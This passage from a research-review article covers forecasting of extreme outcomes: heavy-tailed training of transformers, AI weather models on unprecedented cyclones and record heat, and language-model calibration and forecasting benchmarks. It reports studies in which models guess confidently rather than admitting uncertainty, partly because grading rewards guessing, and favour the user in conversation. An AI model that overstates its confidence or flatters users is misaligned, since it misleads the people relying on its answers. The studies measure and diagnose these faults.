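where R is (log 1/δ)^(3/2) if δ ≥ Ne^(−q), and δ^(−1/q) otherwise.

Here A measures how strongly the task affects the data, B how strongly earlier observations affect later ones, and L how sensitive the network's predictions are to a change in one observation. All three can depend on T. For 1,000 tasks and a δ of 1%, R is 10 with 3 degrees of freedom and 3.2 with 5. Since the bound shrinks as 1/√N, the heavier-tailed mixture would need 10 times as many tasks to get the same guarantee, if the constants were equal. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that heavy tails make generalization worse.

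The second theorem concerns the optimal predictor. If π(θ*) is the prior density at the true task θ*, the average divergence per observation between the data distributions of the posterior's tasks and the true one is at most

[(1 + ρ)/((1 − ρ)T)] · log(1/π(θ*)) + a term of order (log T)/T.

The divergence is a Rényi divergence, which is related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence and has an adjustable parameter ρ between 0 and 1. For a single coefficient 10 standard deviations from the centre, log(1/π(θ*)) is 50.9 under a bell curve and 9.7 under the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom. The bell-curve prior therefore requires about five times as many examples to make the first term equally small. But at 1.5 standard deviations the bell curve gives the smaller value, 2.0 against 2.8, because a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance has less probability there.

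To test these predictions, Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on regression problems with eight coefficients and contexts of up to 64 examples. They drew the coefficients from a normal distribution or from Student-t distributions with 3, 5 or 10 degrees of freedom, all with the same variance. For the test tasks, they used a normal distribution and moved its mean away from zero.

When every training sequence had a new task, light tails gave the lowest error under small shifts, and heavy tails gave the lowest error under large shifts. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed mixtures lost their advantage under large shifts. Mixtures with heavier tails needed more training tasks to outperform the bell curve. Widening the bell curve did not help under large shifts and made predictions worse without a shift, so the advantage of heavy tails came from their shape and not just from a wider spread.

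Bell-curve training was guaranteed an advantage at zero shift, because the test tasks then came from exactly the bell-curve training mixture. The result under large shifts is more informative, but the second theorem probably does not explain most of it. Ridge regression, which with the right setting is the optimal predictor for the bell-curve mixture, had the same error at every shift. By a rough calculation, moving all eight coefficients by 5 standard deviations would raise the optimal predictor's error after 64 examples by less than a tenth. Most of the networks' extra error under large shifts is therefore approximation error, and heavy-tailed training may help mainly because it includes extreme tasks. Azizian and Hasan acknowledge that their evidence for the task selection mechanism is indirect, since they measured prediction error and not the posterior.

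They also tested two kinds of random process. In an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a value fluctuates but keeps drifting back towards a fixed level, and the network had to predict the next value from up to 32 earlier ones. Training on heavy-tailed tasks again gave better predictions under large shifts, and here the predictions were only slightly worse under small ones. The researchers kept the speed of the drift within a narrow range, so only the level could be extreme.

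Azizian and Hasan's experiment with stochastic Volterra equations tested the role of dependence between observations, not the role of heavy tails. These equations have a long memory, so values from far back still affect the next one. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for the process with the strongest memory and barely changed it for the one with the weakest.

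The generalization theorem assumes that outcomes are light-tailed once the task is known, so it offers no guarantee when those outcomes are heavy-tailed. The experiments used squared error, so they can't show whether any of the networks produced the right uncertainty.

### A weather model that had never seen a strong storm

Weather provides a real-world test of how models handle extremes, because models issue forecasts every day and the records go back decades. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and then tested it on the strongest ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is absent from the record.

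Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This excluded almost all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. They also made a control training set of the same size that kept the strong storms. They trained five models on each set and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

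The control version and one trained on all the data forecast these storms fairly well, although both underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms rarely forecast a pressure below 980 hPa. When its forecasts started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Its training data still included equally low pressures from cyclones outside the tropics, but those cyclones form differently and did not help.

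Much of this failure is mismatch error. In the filtered data, no tropical storm deepened past 988 hectopascals, so the optimal predictor for those data would also predict that storms level off there. The filter may have made the test harsher than a natural gap in the record would, because it removed storms just before they became strong but left their earlier stages in place.

Average scores did not reveal the problem, because all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of the Category 5 storms. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some strong storms there, evidently by learning from similar ones elsewhere. A model trained on the whole world can therefore sometimes forecast an event that has no local precedent.

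### Conflicting results on record-breaking weather

Researchers comparing AI weather models with physics-based ones, which simulate the atmosphere from physical equations, have reached opposite conclusions about which forecast extremes better, as *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes. Olivetti and Messori found in 2024 that AI models were slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. Zhang and colleagues (not the team that studied discounted filters) found in 2026 that physics-based models were better at forecasting record heat, cold and wind.

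Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that such studies mostly compare different kinds of forecast. The AI models in those studies gave single values and were trained on squared error, which rewards forecasting the mean. Suppose tomorrow's high has a 90% chance of being 34°C and a 10% chance of being a record 40°C. The best forecast under squared error is 34.6°C, so a model trained this way would never forecast the record in this case, even if it had learned the odds exactly. A physics-based simulation produces one possible outcome, so it will sometimes produce 40°C.

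*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports this argument. It converts single-valued forecasts into probabilities, compares how much information they contain, and finds that AI models were the most informative in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of simulated forecasts whose spread represents uncertainty. They used 2022 land temperatures and defined a record as a value above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 are AI models, and the corrected ensemble is the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical adjustment.

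| Ensemble | Records above every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed per record forecast, 3 days ahead | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models did, but partly because it forecast too many records. Counting missed extremes can't distinguish good forecasts from ones that are too wide.

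The ranking also depended on which data the researchers treated as the truth. Two standard weather reconstructions contained 795,818 and 622,799 records, with only 317,268 in both. The AI models were clearly better against the first, but results against the second were mixed. The AI models were also better at 5,778 weather stations, though about half the station records were above every forecast in their ensembles.

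These results are consistent with the storm experiment. Record July heat in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a global model may have been trained on many similar days. Wessel and colleagues say they have not ruled out problems with extrapolation beyond the training data.

### DeepMind's hurricane model

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest results so far on real storms. The model, from Google DeepMind, predicts the global weather and the properties of individual cyclones together. For storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based ensemble. It also forecast wind speed more accurately than a specialized US hurricane model. For storms that strengthen rapidly, correct warnings as a share of all warnings plus missed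 events rose from just under 0.3 to 0.5.

By September 2026, the model's forecasts of storm paths were beating those of every other public model and the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). In October, it correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

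This model can succeed where FourCastNet failed mainly because its training data included strong storms. Alet and colleagues trained it on gridded weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The gridded data are too coarse to show a storm's peak winds, and the database helped correct this bias. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three AI models on 178 cyclones. The operational ones still forecast storm strengths close to those in the coarse data.

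The model also learned to forecast a distribution instead of a mean. Much of its lead is in predicting storm paths, which depend on large-scale winds that are not rare. FourCastNet predicted paths well even when trained without strong storms. Isaias was a Category 2 storm when it made landfall, so success with it is not evidence about the most extreme cases.

The model's remaining errors are in the tails. Alet and colleagues report that its range of wind speeds is slightly too narrow and its probabilities slightly overconfident at higher wind thresholds. An independent test at the University at Albany covered 385 cyclones from June 2022 to May 2026. The model beat the US government's hurricane model at every lead time from one to five days, according to the Taiwanese news report *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (商傳媒, 2026). But it tended to underestimate storms' peak strength, and its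 distributions were too narrow.

These tests don't show what the model would do with a storm stronger than any in its database. Repeating the removal experiment on this model would help answer that. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) calls it an open question whether models trained on data can produce events more extreme than any in that data.

### A checklist for tails

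1. Check coverage far out and on each side separately. The 95% ranges in the Student-t example looked fine, while outcomes fell outside the 99.9% ranges ten times too often. Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble's errors were mainly on the warm side, which a two-sided check could have understated.

2. Make sure the forecast contains enough samples to show the tail. An event with a 1% probability is absent from 60% of 50-member ensembles, even if the model is perfect. Alet and colleagues found that 1,000 members gave more useful warnings than 50, but extra samples can't correct a distribution whose tails are too thin.

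3. Break scores down by size, using thresholds fixed in advance, and include every forecast. If researchers look only at the days when a record occurred, a forecaster who predicts a record every day looks perfect. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this by counting only the part of the score above a chosen threshold, but for every day, so false alarms count too. The same rule applies when a language model forecasts growth that might suddenly break.

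4. Report the log loss with and without the largest outcomes. In the Student-t example, 72% of samples of 100 outcomes contain nothing beyond 5 standard deviations, so they miss about half of the bell curve's average cost. The extra loss grows with the square of the outcome and has infinite variance, so its average settles slowly even in large samples.

5. Count the extreme cases before giving a verdict. No single number is enough for every purpose, because it depends on the size of the error. If outcomes exceed a stated limit twice as often as they should, a standard test at the 5% level has about an 84% chance of detecting this when the forecasts imply 10 exceedances. That takes 1,000 independent forecasts for a 1% tail and 10,000 for a 0.1% tail. Detecting an excess of only 20% takes about 160 expected exceedances. Twenty storms were enough to expose FourCastNet's failure because it was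 so large, but a model that missed none of 20 storms could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%.

6. Count events, not data points. One heatwave can set records at thousands of neighbouring places and hours, so the hundreds of thousands of records in 2022 represent far fewer independent tests. Wessel and colleagues allowed for this by resampling blocks of data, but they had only one year to draw on.

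7. Find out whether comparable extremes were in the training data, including in other places. If they were, good scores are evidence about rare cases, not unprecedented ones. To test extrapolation, researchers have to remove the extremes and retrain, with a control that loses the same amount of ordinary data.

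## How language models update on evidence and state their confidence

Developers train a language model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant in later stages called post-training. Nobody can write down the mixture behind such a model, but researchers can give it small problems with known answers and see how its forecasts change as it receives evidence.

### Forecasts followed turn by turn

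*BayesBench* uses four such problems and supplies the evidence piece by piece over a conversation. It covers seven open, instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. These models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first, so they are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. As the evidence came in, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability the model assigned to each option letter. They repeated each question with the letters reassigned, because models tend to favor particular letters.

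In the coin problem, the models saw 100 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the researchers compared their forecasts with the (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) rule. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but often stayed too close to one half in smaller models and went too far towards 0 or 1 in larger ones.

Miscounting can't explain this, because every question included the running totals of heads and tails. How the flips were presented did affect accuracy. Forecasts by Qwen 2.5 3B were off by an average of 26 percentage points when the flips arrived one per turn, 15 when they arrived in groups of ten, and 18 when all 100 arrived in one message.

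The wording of the question may explain some of the overshooting. The prompt was to predict the next flip and reply only with A or B. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, always answering heads is right 75% of the time, while answering heads at random 75% of the time is right only 62.5% of the time. A model trained to give correct answers should therefore put nearly all its probability on heads, even if it has inferred the bias perfectly. According to the paper, such questions do not directly measure a model's internal belief.

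In the movie problem, each simulated user belongs to one of four types, which the researchers derived from real ratings. The model sees each type's average rating for each of 50 movies, with labels in place of titles. It then reads one user's ratings, identifies the user's type and predicts the user's rating of another movie. The table gives the total variation distance from the exact answer, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is the maximum.

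| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type, but their rating forecasts were further from the exact ones. Some models predicted modestly better when told which type they had inferred. *BayesBench* concludes that models cannot reliably use what they infer.

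The rating column probably overstates the problem, because the prompt left out how each type rated the target movie, while the exact calculation used that information. The measure also penalizes confidence in the best guess. If the exact forecast gives the most likely rating a probability of 40%, a model that gives that rating 100% is 60 points away, even though it has chosen the best single answer. The larger models may be doing the same thing here as in the coin problem.

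The other two problems are in ordinary language, so they have no exact posterior. One uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The models either read the facts in order or talked to a simulated poster who revealed the same facts. In conversation, they gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault. This pro-user bias was strongest early on, and the larger models lost much of it as more facts came out. Conversation increased the error when the poster was at fault and reduced it when the poster was not, so the overall average error hardly changed for most models.

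In the medical problem, the model rates how urgent a simulated patient's symptoms are. The strongest models gave about 80% probability to the patient's true reporting style, such as exaggerating or downplaying symptoms, but errors about urgency barely fell as patients reported more symptoms. Even when patients reported accurately, the models misrated 54% to 95% of the "urgent" cases, often as emergencies. Caution might explain these errors, since missing an emergency is worse than a false alarm, but it cannot explain why the larger models also downgraded cases that needed observation to "routine". Conversation reduced the probability of the correct rating by 5 to 17 percentage points in five of the seven models and had no clear effect in the two largest.

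### The same forecast with different evidence behind it

Someone who has seen one head in two flips and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 both forecast heads with probability 0.5, but the next flip should change the first forecast much more. Li and colleagues call the current forecast a belief's content. Its weight is the number of new observations it is worth, which is what their memory test measured. Suppose a model sees n flips with a share π of heads, then m new flips with a share κ. Under a flat prior, the forecast should be

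(nπ + mκ + 1)/(n + m + 2).

The forecast then has a slope of a = n/(n + m + 2) on the old share and S = m/(n + m + 2) on the new share. The weight on the old flips is m × a/S, which equals n for a Bayesian. With 64 old flips and 16 new ones, the slopes should be 0.78 and 0.20. A model with slopes of 0.5 and 0.4 treats the 64 old flips as if there were only 20. Because the weight depends on the ratio of the slopes, it stays the same if a model squeezes all its forecasts towards one half.

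In that test, the models received the 64 flips as a list and gave them too little weight. Li and colleagues also replaced the list with its counts. The counts are a sufficient statistic, so the weight should again be 64, but it ranged from 9 to 151 across the nine open models. The weight also depended on whether the question was about the expected number of heads in the next 100 flips or the chance of heads on the next flip.

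| Model | List, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

If 12 heads in 16 new flips should raise a forecast from 0.50 to 0.55, a model with a weight of 151 would raise it only to 0.52, and one with a weight of 9 would raise it to 0.65. A calibration check before the new flips would not detect either error.

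The researchers confirmed this by pairing lists with summaries that gave almost the same forecast, then adding the same 16 flips to both. In five of the six models they could run themselves, one forecast moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. The summary's forecast moved further in four of these models, and the list's moved further in the fifth.

Li and colleagues propose that models re-estimate the weight of the evidence behind a forecast from the text each time, rather than keeping a count of it. To test this, they altered Llama 3.1 8B's internal values to imitate the effect of a record of coin flips with more heads. The forecast changed as intended, but after 16 new flips at most 12% of the change remained, compared with 42% when a real record had produced the change. A neutral passage of the same length did not erase the change. In Qwen3.8 27B, which has a partly recurrent design,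 the effect of the same intervention lasted about as well as that of real evidence, so the explanation may not apply to every architecture.

Reasoning corrected the weight given to both summaries and lists in three of the Qwen models. When a model miscounted the flips, its answer followed the wrong total. Among the proprietary models, GPT-6 Sol still gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. When an assistant compresses a long conversation into a summary, its later forecasts can change too slowly or too quickly, and no constant correction can fix both errors.

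### Three measures of confidence in an answer

When people ask a model for advice, researchers can measure its confidence in three ways:

- **Output probability:** the probability the model gives to the words of its answer, which users rarely see.
- **Stated confidence:** a percentage or a phrase such as "very high" that the model gives when someone asks how sure it is.
- **Abstention:** whether the model answers at all or admits that it does not know.

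These measures of confidence can differ. A model might give an answer an output probability of 55%, state 90% confidence when asked, and otherwise present the answer without expressing any doubt.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. To calculate expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table shows their results averaged over the six models.

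| How the researchers read confidence | Base | Instruction-tuned, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Output probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Calibration got worse on every measure, while accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. For the letter probabilities, instruction tuning added 0.13 to the calibration error, and the chat format added only 0.03.

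The last three rows exaggerate the problem in everyday use, where users normally ask only about the answer the model chose. For these rows, the researchers asked about all four options in turn, three of which were wrong, so a model that claimed 95% confidence in every option would have an error of 0.70.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how they measured it. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. When the answers appeared to be the model's own, the average confidence levels for the four options added up to between about 200% and 315%, though only one option can be right.

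Some extra confidence in a model's own answers makes sense. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct option on 69% of the questions, while an option picked at random would be correct 25% of the time. The experiment attributed wrong options to the model, which rarely happens in normal use, so the error comes partly from the mismatch between the test and normal use. But calibration was also worse for "own" answers on open-ended questions, which have no list of options, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

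The pro-user bias in *BayesBench* concerned who was to blame, not whose answer was correct, so it need not conflict with this result. The two could be related, since the model's own supportive replies stayed in the context of the Reddit conversations and may have influenced its later judgments.

### What training and grading reward

Training on text does little to make a model overconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for this. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it rates most probable, scaling them all down by the same factor would reduce the log loss, so good training should already have made that adjustment. The argument guarantees only a weak form of calibration, at a single probability threshold. But it fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions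 before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. If it is asked for the birthday of someone its training text never mentions, it should give each date a probability of about 1/365, so any date it writes is almost certainly wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that good text predictors should make some such errors even under ideal conditions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

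Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded this way, so developers who optimize for them encourage guessing.

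Tests that ignore confidence explain why models guess, but not why their probabilities become too extreme. Rewarding correct answers during training can also make probabilities too extreme, because always giving the most likely answer earns more points than choosing answers in proportion to their odds. If the evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being right, training therefore pushes the model's output probability for that answer towards 100%, and the output probability no longer shows how likely the answer is to be right.

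*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) provides direct evidence that rewards affect overconfidence by comparing the same small models trained with different rewards. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. Heavier penalties for overconfidence reduced it, with similar trends across three models and several data sets.

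Human preferences can have a similar effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models, which score answers during post-training, favored confident responses regardless of quality. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that models can learn to match a user's beliefs, and predicts that calibration will keep getting worse until developers measure it routinely.

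### Guessing rates

Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, built a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, because tests without a penalty reward models for attempting every question. The current version has 3,000 open-ended questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its "hallucination rate" as

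wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October, both at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%.

The guessing rate does not measure calibration, because it does not depend on the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on each of 400 questions and reports 50% confidence on each. If it answers all of them, it gets about 200 wrong and its guessing rate is 100%. If it declines them all, the rate is 0%. The model is perfectly calibrated in both cases, and the rate changes only because of how often it answers.

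The formula for the guessing rate leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 48, which, together with its guessing rate, implies that it answered about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% wrongly. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Users might prefer Claude if they can easily check answers and Gemini otherwise.

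Guessing rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. The incentives are also beginning to change. In the firm's main index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and a low guessing rate for 5%. By a rough calculation, one more guess would raise the index score of a model with Claude Opus 5.5's results only if the guess had more than about an 80% chance of being right.

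### Flawed inference or incentives

Post-training incentives are probably the main cause of overconfident factual answers, while flawed inference is the main reason models weigh evidence inconsistently.

Weak inference alone shouldn't make a model trained on log loss overconfident in common cases. If the model extracts too little information from its context, it gets the lowest loss by averaging its predictions over the contexts it cannot tell apart. General overconfidence therefore suggests that the model was trained on a different objective or tested on cases unlike those in training.

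The MMLU results fit this explanation. The average calibration error of the letter probabilities rose from 0.06 after training on ordinary text to 0.22 after instruction tuning, an increase equal to nearly three quarters of the final error. This only roughly indicates the effect of incentives, because calibration errors do not simply add up, and instruction tuning also changes the data and the answer format.

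Additional training can also restore much of the lost calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of a Qwen3 4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning, using different methods on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers, reduced the calibration error to 0.034, while more reinforcement learning left it at 0.135. The model could therefore learn much better confidence estimates with a different objective, although the training data included exercises in judging its own answers.

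Incentives do not fully explain calibration errors. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made overconfidence on mathematics worse, but the models already had calibration errors above 0.3 before this training. Base models were also poor at stating their confidence as percentages in the MMLU tests. This could be due to a mismatch between the training data and the task, since ordinary text probably contains few examples of people giving a percentage for an exam answer and then learning whether they were right.

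The evidence-weight results are harder to attribute to either incentives or mismatch. Qwen3.5 397B treated the same summary as 9 flips under one question and 25 under another, although both questions have the same Bayesian answer for a coin with a fixed bias. A wrong prior about the coin would affect both answers alike, so it wouldn't explain the difference. But misweighting evidence can make forecasts change too little or too much, so it can't account for overconfidence that always goes in one direction.

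The larger models' overshooting could have arisen before or during post-training, and *BayesBench* can't show which because it tested only instruction-tuned models. Giving the base versions the same coin flips would help distinguish the two. If a base model tracked the Bayesian forecast and its instruction-tuned version overshot, post-training would be the likely cause. If both overshot by the same amount, the problem would predate post-training.

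## Testing AI forecasters where outcomes can be extreme

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on yes-or-no questions about real events. One of the main tests, ForecastBench, takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases such as economic statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Earlier that year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put the humans ahead by 0.017 on the Brier score and extrapolated that AI systems would reach parity in November.

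ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, as Epoch AI explains. On market questions, someone who submitted the market price would score 70.9, according to *The copier line* (2026), an analysis of 423,396 forecasts. The superforecasters' median scored 75.6, and the top AI system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6. But 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price.

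Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and mostly worked alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also lists the age of the data as a caveat.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with current human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the platform's team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026. That difference is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the difference was 20 points. Most of the best bots are specialized systems that search for news and combine several forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months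 behind them.

Published evidence on calibration lags behind improvements in accuracy. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.10 to 0.12 for the stated probabilities of Claude Sonnet 4 and two open models, about twice the human baseline of 0.055. All three models are much older than the systems that now match superforecasters.

An AI forecaster that matches humans can still miss the surprises that humans miss. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. His example is that in mid-2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year.

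### Forecasting amounts

Yes-or-no questions limit how wrong a forecast can be. But someone planning hospital beds needs to know how many patients to expect, and a forecast of that number can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

A quantile forecast gives levels that the outcome should stay below with stated probabilities. If a forecaster's 90th percentile for next month's cases is 500, she thinks there is a 90% chance of fewer than 500. Pinball loss scores one such level. For a probability τ, a stated level q and an outcome y, it is

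τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

The penalty for a 90th-percentile forecast is 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above it and 0.1 for each unit the outcome is below it. Raising the forecast by one unit therefore adds 0.1 to the penalty when the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts 0.9 when the outcome is above it. These changes balance on average when 90% of outcomes are below the forecast, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true 90th percentile.

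The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, assesses the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1(z ≥ y) equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles. CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and lower scores are better.

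Suppose an outbreak causes 100 cases a week, and two people forecast the weekly number of cases ten weeks from now. The cautious forecaster spreads her probability evenly from 0 to 400, and the bold forecaster spreads his evenly from 0 to 4,000. Growth then stops, and the tenth week has 300 cases.

| | Cautious forecast | Bold forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | 40, 200, 360 | 400, 2,000, 3,600 |
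| Probability of more than 100 cases | 75% | 97.5% |
| Brier score for more than 100 cases | 0.0625 | 0.0006 |
| Pinball loss at the 90th percentile | 6 | 330 |
| CRPS | 58 | 1,056 |

The bold forecast is almost perfect on whether cases will rise, but its CRPS is 18 times worse because it gives far too much probability to levels above 300. Asking whether cases would reach 1,000 would have revealed this error, since the bold forecast gave that a 75% chance. If growth had continued and cases had reached 3,000, the bold forecast would have had the better CRPS, 583 against 2,733.

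### Ranges that are too narrow

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search a fixed collection of news articles. None came close to 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the answer 79.1% of the time, GPT-5.4's 75.3% and DeepSeek v3.2's 61.5%. Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company.

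The ranges were even worse when the prompt did not specify a confidence level, with GPT-5.4's coverage falling to 68.2%. More reasoning raised coverage from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 but made little difference for GPT-5.1.

Qin and Andriushchenko also report that coverage falls as answers get larger. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Even perfect forecasts would show some decline, because sorting questions by their answers puts unexpectedly high outcomes in the top group. Sorting by the model's median forecast would avoid this.

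The researchers scored ranges on a log scale so that questions with large numbers would not dominate the average. Their score adds the log of the ratio between the two ends of the range to 20 times the distance, on the log scale, by which the answer falls outside the range. For a range from 50 to 200, the width adds 1.4 to the score, and an answer of 400 adds another 13.9. An answer of 400,000 would add the same 13.9 for a range from 50,000 to 200,000. Under CRPS, the penalty for the second error would be 1,000 times as large as for the first.

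There is some evidence that specialized systems handle numerical questions well. Metaculus found that its bot team in the spring 2026 tournament scored 3.47 points above the professionals on numerical questions, but 2.51 points below them on yes-or-no questions. Only 21 questions were numerical, and Metaculus warns against giving this result much weight.

### Growth that breaks

Several of these results suggest that better models make better numerical forecasts. But Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that better models make worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing or fall.

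The researchers tested 29 models from seven companies, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked their capability on an index that combines many benchmarks. Each model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast, from which the researchers calculated the CRPS. They computed the rank correlation between capability and accuracy across models, which is positive when more capable models tend to forecast better.

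The first test used simulated worlds from *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026). These are games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build competing empires. A model reads a report on an unfinished game and forecasts quantities such as an empire's treasury, population or territory at seven future dates. The outcomes cannot be in the model's training data because the games are new.

The second test used 50 synthetic epidemics. In each, infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced transmission, then peaked and declined. The models saw the first 60 days as an unlabeled list of numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In a control test, the numbers grew linearly before a similar fall.

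| Series | Forecast horizon | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Game worlds | Shortest | +0.67 |
| Game worlds | Longest | −0.42 |
| Synthetic epidemics | All | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with a fall | 210 steps | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
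| Measles in US states | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Influenza, recent US seasons | All | +0.14 |

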